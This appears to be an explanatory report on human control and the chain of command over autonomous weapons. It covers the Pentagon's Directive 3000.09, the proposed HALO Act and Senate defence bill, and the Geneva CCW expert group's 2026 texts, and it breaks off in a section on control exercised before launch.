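# Human control and the chain of command over autonomous weapons: can the requirement work, and is it proportionate?

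## What are autonomous weapons, and what does human control of them mean?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Engaging a target means applying force to it, usually by firing at it or by flying into it and exploding. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against other machines. Guns on warships shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and the Israeli Harpy drone has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Newer designs can look for vehicles on land, where civilians live and drive. Since 2014 governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, and much of the argument has been about how much control people must keep. The talks have produced agreed drafts but no treaty. In November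 2026 a conference of the CCW's members ended without a mandate to negotiate one, because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The main official definitions are similar. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American practice, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses much the same test, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how such weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure features such as heat, shape, speed or radio emissions, and it strikes when the readings match a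 stored "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts a landmine as a crude autonomous weapon, while the Pentagon excludes mines from its directive.

### One attack, step by step

Every attack has roughly the same steps. A person or machine must find an object, identify it as a target, choose to attack it and fire, and there may be a chance to stop the attack. Weapons differ in which of these steps a person performs.

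| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Weapon needing human approval | Supervised air-defence gun | Weapon searching an area alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the area and type of target | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Find an object | Person, using sensors | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| Identify it as a target | Person | Weapon proposes, person checks | Weapon | Weapon |
| Choose to attack it | Person | Person | Weapon | Weapon |
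| Fire | On the crew's command | Only after a person authorises it | Weapon | Weapon |
| Stop the attack | Crew holds fire | Person withholds approval | Person can interrupt | Often nobody |

The crew of a remotely piloted drone work from a ground station and still make the decisions. The British government told parliament in 2012 that its Reaper drones released weapons only on the flight crew's command. It said the crew worked under the same rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire) as pilots in a cockpit. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, reproduces this statement.

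Human approval means that the weapon cannot engage until a person authorises it, which is often called having a "human in the loop". The American company Anduril makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets, and it has marketed them as weapons that an operator merely supervises. Yet Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call once an Altius has found a possible target. Approval can thus depend on a setting and a standing order rather than on what the machine is able to do, and an army in a hurry could change both.

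Under human supervision, or a "human on the loop", the weapon engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, once the crew switch a ship's close-in guns to automatic mode, the system detects and tracks incoming missiles and fires at them unless somebody intervenes. Under the Pentagon's definition, operators of supervised weapons must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether they can do so depends heavily on how many seconds they have.

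Artillery can also deliver a weapon that searches alone. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) uses the German SMArt 155 shell as its example. A commander positions the search area shortly before launch. After release, the weapon's sensors scan that area for, say, the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon strikes the first object that matches, which could be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. The commander controls the weapon only through prior limits, meaning bounds on targets, area, duration and number of engagements that people set before activation. With a shell, the area is small and the search is short, so the commander can know a good deal about what is in the area. The V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, reportedly uses AI to find and attack targets with no radio link. It belongs in the same column of the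 table, although its users may know far less about what it will hit.

It is sometimes unclear whether an operator has chosen a target or only described one. The Pentagon treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general. The chair of the Geneva talks recorded much the same distinction in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. But suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a scout saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The Pentagon's definition does not settle whether the operator's selection still covers the individual tanks. According to Just Security, which gives this example, sending the drones to look for them would arguably break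 the link to the original human choice.

Experts also disagree over whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by what its owner lets it do. The Geneva chair insisted on capability. Just Security also considers the owner's choice, which outsiders often cannot check. In 2021, for example, UN investigators reported on the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, apparently without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

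Decision-support systems are different from autonomous weapons. They propose or rank targets or actions for people to decide on, and do not apply force themselves. A program that lists buildings for an air force to bomb is a decision-support system, however sophisticated, because nothing happens until a person acts on the list. The ICRC leaves such tools out of its definition of autonomous weapons, and its *Frequently asked questions* lists the two as different military uses of AI. The legal distinction is clear enough, but in practice a tired officer who accepts every entry on the list may contribute no more judgement, and arguably less, than the commander who launched the shell.

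### Why the law requires a responsible command

The chain of command is the line of people through which military orders, authority and responsibility pass. It runs from a government down through levels of commanders to whoever activates or fires the weapon, and reports go back up it. Commanders can tell subordinates what to do, restrain them, and punish them or refer them for punishment.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, makes this structure a condition of being an armed force. Article 1 of the Hague Regulations, the 1907 rules on land warfare, gives militias and volunteer corps the rights of belligerents only if they meet four conditions, the first being that a person responsible for his subordinates commands them. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines armed forces in general as the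 organised forces, groups and units under a command that answers to a party to the conflict for its subordinates' conduct, and requires them to have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. (The United States and Türkiye, among others, have not joined the Protocol.) Both articles require responsible command because the law lets combatants kill enemy combatants without facing trial for murder, which is workable only if somebody has the power to make them keep the rules.

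Neither article mentions machines or requires a person to approve each shot. But they imply that a weapon cannot take the place of a subordinate, because a court martial cannot try it and fear of punishment cannot restrain it. Responsibility must therefore rest with the people who field the weapon, set its limits and switch it on. The ICRC bases a similar position on the rules on attacks, some of which address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In its reading, people must judge whether an attack is lawful and answer for that judgement. With an autonomous weapon, they have to make that judgement in advance, for every strike the weapon might make. Negotiators in Geneva included the link to command in their drafts, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement by an international campaign coalition, responds to a paragraph that included the phrase "chain of human command and control".

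Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides human control among three groups. Designers choose the training data and the operator's display; commanders decide where, against what and for how long to use the weapon; and operators guide it, watch it and shut it off. The article treats the operator as in some ways the person with the least control, which is almost the opposite of how the operator is seen in public debate.

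### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase comes from Article 36, a group named after the article of Additional Protocol I on legal review of new weapons. In 2013 the group noticed a gap in British policy. A defence minister, Lord Astor, had told the House of Lords that March that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine paper that it would be only "a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Both statements could be true if "human control" meant only that a person set up the mission, and Article 36 wanted to rule out that reading.

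Its April 2013 paper therefore called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and set three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. A memo that November added an example that has recurred in the debate ever since. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop but has no control over the attack.

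The words "over individual attacks" matter more than their later neglect would suggest. Article 36 (2016) argued that the law attaches human judgement to each attack, and that autonomy could stretch the idea of "an attack" until one approval covered a whole campaign. Most people who borrowed the phrase dropped the ending. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that without it nobody could tell whether the control was over weapons, over their critical functions or over attacks. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, finds a looseness in the original paper as well. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), he observes that Article 36 used the term first for a duty that states owe in each attack and then, a page later, as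 a test of which weapons to forbid. (LAWS is the diplomats' abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

### Why governments prefer other words

The United States adopted its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in 2012, before Article 36 published its paper. American officials object to the word "control" as much as to "meaningful". Zamani quotes their argument that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties, and that no single level of human judgement suits every context, since a computer may do some tasks better than a person. An ordinary homing missile shows why this objection has force. Nobody can steer it after launch, yet the pilot who fired it at a particular aircraft plainly exercised judgement. But "appropriate" also leaves a government free to decide that very little judgement is appropriate, and the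 Americans have said openly that they want the standard to vary with circumstances.

Other governments defend the same freedom in different ways. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate accepted that human control helps to secure compliance with the law but said each state should choose its own forms and methods of control (the transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Türkiye stated for the record that month that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control.

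The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body that discusses autonomous weapons under the CCW, tried to combine the two terms in its December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), which used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This compromise did not specify when the judgement must happen. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegates whether it could come before the weapon selects a target. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) held that how control is characterised matters more than which term is used. That seems right, because a government that accepts "meaningful" but reads it as a single decision at launch has conceded less than one that accepts "appropriate" and requires approval of every strike.

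Critics have long complained that the "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is vague. Article 36 conceded in 2016 that the word was a placeholder, but replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as empty until states spelled out the content. This is a sound defence of the word, but it gives no guidance to a lieutenant with a drone. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) shows that interpretations have diverged widely. Some people take meaningful control to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises some of it by writing the targeting code.

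Holland Michel's other complaint, that the standard is too passive, is more serious. An army can have an override switch, a trained operator and a named commander, and still have nobody thinking about the strike. He proposes "mindful" control, in which the user pays attention and actively exercises judgment. The gap is real, but his remedy would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can confirm that a switch exists much more easily than that the user was paying attention.

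Lena Trabucco, a scholar of AI and international law, argues in a Modern War Institute article that the law of war does not explicitly require human control, only that weapons and their use comply with the law. She objects to all three of Article 36's requirements, saying that the law already requires the information, that accountability applies after the attack, and that a positive human action for each engagement sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy useful. Her point about accountability is weaker than it looks, since people who expect to answer for a strike may set tighter limits beforehand. Her point about speed is serious, but it leaves open whether human control is worth the lost speed.

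### Two meanings of proportionality

Three rules of IHL govern attacks. Distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality in attack forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to check the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

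The debate on human control also uses "proportionality" in a second sense, which comes from the way courts and legislators assess rules. The proportionality of the requirement is the question whether the burden of a control rule is justified by the harm it prevents, given the alternatives. A commander applies proportionality in attack to one attack at a time, with civilian harm on one side and military advantage on the other. Governments judge the proportionality of the requirement for a whole class of weapons or situations. They have to count the lives the rule saves against slower defences, extra crews, dependence on radio links and perhaps their own soldiers' deaths, and to ask whether some lighter rule would do as well. (Human rights law has yet another proportionality test, for police use of force, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)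 invokes when it warns that autonomous weapons could spread to law enforcement.)

Whether an attack is proportionate and whether a rule requiring human approval is proportionate are separate questions. If a dozen missiles are coming at a destroyer far out at sea, with no civilian vessel near, letting its guns fire by themselves raises hardly any issue of proportionality in attack. A rule requiring human approval for every shot would be hard to justify there, because the crew might die waiting for approval and the rule would protect almost nobody. In a crowded city the same rule could well be justified, but an officer who followed it to the letter could still approve a strike that killed far too many civilians.

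## What do current rules and proposals require?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so an army that fields one today must follow the general law of war and its own government's rules. The United States has published its rules in some detail, and members of Congress have proposed writing parts of them into law. At least one AI company has tried to keep its own limits in a military contract, and governments meeting in Geneva have agreed on a non-binding text.

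### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires the people who build and buy autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". This standard does not require that a person approve a strike, and the directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons have a separate duty to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

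Beneath this standard, the directive sets more concrete requirements. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an adaptive enemy and completes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off or get further input from the operator. The operator's display must clearly show which actions fall to the person and which to the machine, report the system's status, and offer a clear way to switch functions off. The directive treats minimising failure as cutting unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", rather than the lowest possible level, while still achieving the mission. It expressly rejects the idea that the safest weapon is one that never engages.

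Most new autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research under secretary's place. At the first stage, these officials check whether the planned design leaves room for human judgement, keeps engagements within limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. At the second, they want demonstrations, including proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The 2023 version added a working group to support them, which gave the review an administrative structure, as Scharre (2023) noted in an annotated copy for the think tank CNAS. A substantial change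 in the software, mission, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures can trigger the whole process again. A weapon approved for the open sea would therefore probably need fresh approval before use in a port city.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against very fast or massed attacks, provided they fire only at materiel (equipment rather than people);
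- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

A destroyer's automatic guns fall under the second exemption. Weapons in all four exempt categories still have to meet the design standard and pass an ordinary legal review. The first exemption depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, so a drone that could attack by itself may qualify if its makers and owners don't designate a mode for doing so. The directive forbids commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside its exemption without specific approval. Whether commanders obey this rule when they are losing a battle depends on discipline, because the weapon itself doesn't have to prevent such use.

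The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the reviewing officials. The design standard still formally applies, but the waiver removes the review in which officials outside the programme check that the weapon meets it.

A defence official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. This seems to conflict with the directive's text, which sets out how to approve weapons that can attack without an operator once activated. The official may have used "the loop" to mean everything from design to activation. If so, the claim is true of almost any weapon and repeats the ambiguity that Article 36 found in British policy in 2013.

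The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that, among other things, told the Pentagon to rewrite it, and NOTUS reported a deadline of early September. The provisions described here date from 2023, and a rewrite could change any of them. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what changes the department was considering, and had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the previous update, was less worried because he trusted the armed forces to insist on weapons that work reliably. That reassurance applies more to malfunctions than to the risk that a commander uses a reliable weapon with too little thought. Horowitz also suggested that Congress write the human role into law.

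### The HALO Act

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced a bill to do that on 8 June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act (S. 4697), copies much of the directive and tightens it. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets.

The bill's main addition is a "designated commander", who is accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements" however much AI contributed to it. This person must exercise ultimate discretion, judgement and control over the use of force. The bill defines the designated commander as the "highest ranking commissioned officer within the chain of command" with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a general responsible for thousands of drones on another continent. A general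 in that position could not examine every strike, and the words "class of engagements" suggest that the drafters did not expect this. The general could presumably authorise a class in advance, such as attacks on armoured vehicles in one valley for one night, and be accountable for all of them. The bill therefore makes it easier to identify who is accountable, but does little to ensure that this person knows much about the attack.

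The weapon must also stay within limits on targets, place and time, and may not widen them without explicit human authorisation. It must record target data, its decision logic and its operators' actions. The defence secretary would have 90 days to issue rules placing these weapons under the same command hierarchy as any other military operation.

The bill also restricts armed uncrewed platforms that lose communications. If the link fails or degrades, the platform must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. The 2023 directive has no such rule; it only lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers have to guard against. However, the bill forbids attacks on "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has selected, which implies that an operator may select a class or type beforehand. On that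 reading, a drone whose operator had chosen a particular model of tank before take-off could still search for and attack such tanks after the enemy jammed it. This may be a drafting error, because elsewhere the bill follows the Pentagon in treating a model of tank as too general to count as a specific target group.

The bill is stricter than the directive in several places. A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt from senior review only if it lacked the "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system", whatever its owners intended. A drone kept under human approval only by a setting or a standing order would therefore lose the exemption. Supervised defences would need review if their engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, and officials would have to certify that the systems can tell military targets from civilians there. The bill has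 no waiver for urgent need. Testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to judge and can reject what the machine suggests, but the bill does not require this.

An exception for time-critical defence shows how hard these rules are to draft. It lifts most of the requirements when there is too little time for a person to authorise each interception and nobody could reasonably foresee death or serious injury. It covers systems that only defend against incoming munitions or, as a separate item, "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters presumably meant defence against drones, but as punctuated the text exempts drones themselves, subject to the same two conditions. The enforcement clause has a similar problem, because it requires the department to stop using any non-compliant weapon immediately and then calls for any justification for continuing to use it.

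The Senate referred the HALO Act to its Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it. The committee adopted a different text two days later. The HALO Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The Senate defence bill

The committee's preferred text came mostly from two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority accepted it into the draft National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework that keeps the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to make it more specific. Weapons would have to allow an operator to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack. They would also need fail-safes that permit manual control, adequate monitoring data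 for the people in charge, and records of how the weapons selected targets. The bill would also write the directive's senior reviews into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Under the Senate committee's text, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The HALO Act calls for ultimate discretion, judgement and control. The committee's wording is weaker on its face, because a person can bear responsibility for a strike without having had any chance to influence it, but its text also requires means of supervision and intervention, which make up some of the difference. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI and proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, so it was not trying to hold these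 weapons back.

Testing is a weak point. The bill would make the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected against a capable enemy, but the department's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funds by two-thirds.

The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June. The draft had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it ahead of the September deadline for the new directive. The House Armed Services Committee had approved a less detailed version on 5 June, which tells the Pentagon to update its directive, lists many of the same issues to consider, and otherwise leaves the decisions to the Pentagon. The two chambers must agree on one text before any of these provisions can become law, and in the summer Liang considered their prospects uncertain.

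### Limits in suppliers' contracts

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can also restrict how the buyer uses it. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to adopt a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic had safeguards against the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. When it refused contract changes that would have removed these safeguards, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it in February and March.

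It is reasonable to object to leaving such limits to suppliers, because a company is outside the chain of command, voters cannot remove its managers, and it may know little about how a unit uses its product. The Pentagon's position, its official told NOTUS, is that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use, not the software. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails. And while the government is rewriting its own directive, a contract may be the only written limit that the government cannot change alone. The dispute showed that this protection is weak, because a large customer can punish a supplier that insists on such a limit or look for one that does not.

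Even if the limit had remained intact, it would not have affected most current military uses of the technology. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran, and American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled a military facility. NOTUS does not establish that Claude proposed the school. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, and the HALO Act excludes from its main requirements systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. The Senate defence bill goes further and would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without an appropriate level of human judgement.

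### The text that Geneva agreed

The GGE, which works by consensus, adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, the chair told a later meeting whose automatic transcript the United Nations has published. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 is the natural comparison, and the main changes are these:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
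|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law that control must serve | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | No reference |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Manufacture and transfer | States to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | No such paragraph |

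The final report keeps a description of autonomous weapons, restrictions on those that cannot comply with the law, and the statement that compliance requires human involvement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls it "significantly watered down" and blames states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. It also lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the losses. These terms are not in the December draft, so a later version must have added them. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability in the draft of 3 September, which suggests that they were removed in the last two days of the talks.

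Human Rights Watch also complains, probably with some overstatement, that the text now covers only IHL rather than all international law. Israel had asked for a reference to IHL alone, but the chair's summary of the final text refers to international law applicable in armed conflict, a phrase from the CCW's preamble. Norway understood this wording to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. Pakistan objected that a phrase about armed conflict would leave out duties that arise before any attack is being considered.

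The removal of design and development matters more, because designers have so much control over these weapons. It is also odd, since the Pentagon's own directive consists mainly of rules about design.

The United Nations transcript of 3 September records why the chair dropped the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while the softer "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. The chair left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

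### Why the order of the words mattered

Delegations spent much of the final session on whether to say "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Human" applies to both nouns in the first phrase but only to "judgement" in the second.

Israel wanted the new word order because the older phrase, read as a single idea, could suggest that a person continuously controls the weapon while it operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement through the design, the mission plan and the decision to activate. Britain supported the change on the grounds that armed forces control their weapons in many ways, including technical ones, but the judgement that the law demands must stay human. Pakistan replied that people also choose the search area, the time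 limit and the target profile, and that "control" on its own might be read to mean that a machine can control itself. Norway was sceptical too, but said it could accept the change if the rest of the package preserved the substance.

The chair tried to reassure the sceptics with a sentence making clear that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly. Alongside such a sentence, the word order in "control and human judgement" weakens the requirement only a little. But such phrases are usually quoted alone, and then it weakens the requirement more, because "human" no longer modifies "control". Human Rights Watch described the final text as requiring "human control and judgment", which puts "human" back before "control" without comment.

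The ICRC narrowed the apparent disagreement by arguing that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Ireland proposed wording that would require people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this would be impossible in air defence, and delegations also disagreed about whether a decision before launch could be enough.

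### Duties or options?

Both versions list measures through which states are to exercise control. In the December draft these include a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessment of the legal obligations; limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements; a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters; and a way to deactivate it in time. (The list is point 7 of part III in that draft. It was paragraph 38 when the final session began, 37 on 3 September and, to judge from Türkiye's references, 36 a day later.)

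Even the December draft only recommended these measures. It provided that states "should" ensure control through them, among other means. Elsewhere, it provided that states "must" ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. A state could therefore treat a limit on the number of engagements as advice, but it would still have to ensure that someone was accountable.

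In September Israel wanted the opening words to make the list plainly optional, with measures that states can use "where appropriate". It reported that South Korea and the United States read the list much as it did, and Canada also denied that the measures were cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that such phrasing turned essential safeguards into choices. The ICRC and Egypt held that every measure applies to every autonomous weapon, even though the details vary. The ICRC pointed out that the list sets no maximum area or duration, and that some items require only that users be able to do something, not that they do it each time. The ICRC's argument seems better, because a commander who cannot limit where a weapon searches or how long it runs has no obvious way to predict whom it will hit, and the law on attacks requires some such prediction. But Israel's side has a point about particular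 measures, since a shell that searches for a few seconds has little need for an off switch.

The chair's solution was an opening sentence that left unclear whether the measures were mandatory or optional. Norway admired this, and Pakistan was content to leave it alone if the group could not agree on a duty. The ambiguity helped to produce a consensus, and it lets each side keep its own reading. The chair's proposals also dropped the explicit reference to the number of engagements, on the ground that "scale of operation" already covers it. This loss is smaller but may matter more in the field. Norway and Nigeria both asked for the reference to be restored. Norway argued that a weapon that needs fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes is more likely to stay within what its commander intended.

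### Where governments stand on binding rules

Türkiye joined the consensus, but its conditions show how little the report's wording settles. It stated for the record that even the paragraphs containing "must" only restate each state's existing obligations, and that accepting them does not concede that they are customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. This matters to Türkiye because it has not joined Additional Protocol I. Its list of the "must" paragraphs omits the one on control measures, although it said the list was incomplete. Türkiye also opposes using the report as a step towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

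Israel also considers existing IHL sufficient, and regards judgement and control as possible ways to comply with it that have no separate legal force. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. In September it wanted a new mandate that would keep the GGE as a forum for discussion. The United States agrees with Russia that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026. China was less definite. In its statement, it supported further development of rules within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not commit to a treaty.

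The ICRC also derives a requirement for control over effects from existing law, but it wants a treaty because the general rules are not specific enough about these weapons. Before the final session, ICRC (2026) welcomed the draft's elements as a record of where states had converged, and said that any binding instrument must keep them and add restrictions on targets. Israel and the ICRC therefore agree that the law already requires control, but Israel concludes that a new instrument is unnecessary, while the ICRC concludes that states should have no difficulty signing one.

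By early September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, and 70 of them were CCW members, a majority of the convention's 128 parties. The Stop Killer Robots campaign published a higher count during the Review Conference in November, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a treaty within a year. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority of any size could not force negotiations.

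The conference, which ended on 21 November, asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding, according to the Guardian's account, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). That account stresses Russia's objections, whereas JURIST holds the United States responsible too. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The title of Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, summarizes the outcome.

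Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. The new mandate is slightly better, since it calls for an instrument and gives the drafters an end date. But it also lets a government that opposes binding rules help write the text for two more years and then refuse to consent to its becoming legally binding.

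## How is control exercised before a weapon is launched?

Israel's view that people can exercise judgement before launch matters most for a weapon that searches an area on its own, because they may not be able to do so later. Suppose an army believes that enemy rocket launchers are moving around a valley but does not know exactly where, so it wants to send a weapon to find and destroy them. Whether people control that attack depends on a series of decisions, the earliest of which engineers may have made years before.

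### From design to activation

The designers choose the sensors and build the target profile. They need to know what a launcher looks like to those sensors, and what else in a valley looks similar, such as a logging lorry. A profile can also give good results while relying on the wrong feature. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. If all the training pictures of launchers came from forests, a weapon could learn to detect trees instead.

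Test engineers have to catch such mistakes and establish where the weapon works and how often it fails. They need to test it in conditions like those of the valley, including fog, dust and enemy decoys. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a ground robot that reports 95% confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. That figure describes how well the object fits the robot's model. In fog, or when the enemy has cut out cardboard wheels to fool the sensor, it may have little to do with whether the object is a truck. If testers mistake the robot's confidence for its accuracy, their report will mislead everyone who relies on it.

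Government lawyers then review the weapon and decide whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. They rely on the test results and an honest account of how the army means to use it. In Australia, this review is part of the same stage as testing, certification and training, according to Devitt's summary of a government paper submitted to the Geneva talks in 2019. The review's conclusion can become wrong if the army later uses the weapon somewhere else, or if new software changes how it recognises targets. Countries also have no common standard for these reviews. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) point out that criteria may differ radically between countries, and that a weapon that fails an American review today could pass a later one because policy has changed.

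Ministers and senior headquarters write the rules of engagement, which set out how forces may use the weapon in a particular conflict. They need to understand how the weapon picks targets as well as the politics of the war. Rules written for pilots may be hard to apply, because an order to identify the target before firing does not specify whether a sensor match counts as identification. Rules of engagement can also lead to changes in a weapon's design. An early version of Brimstone, a British air-launched missile, worked only in an autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

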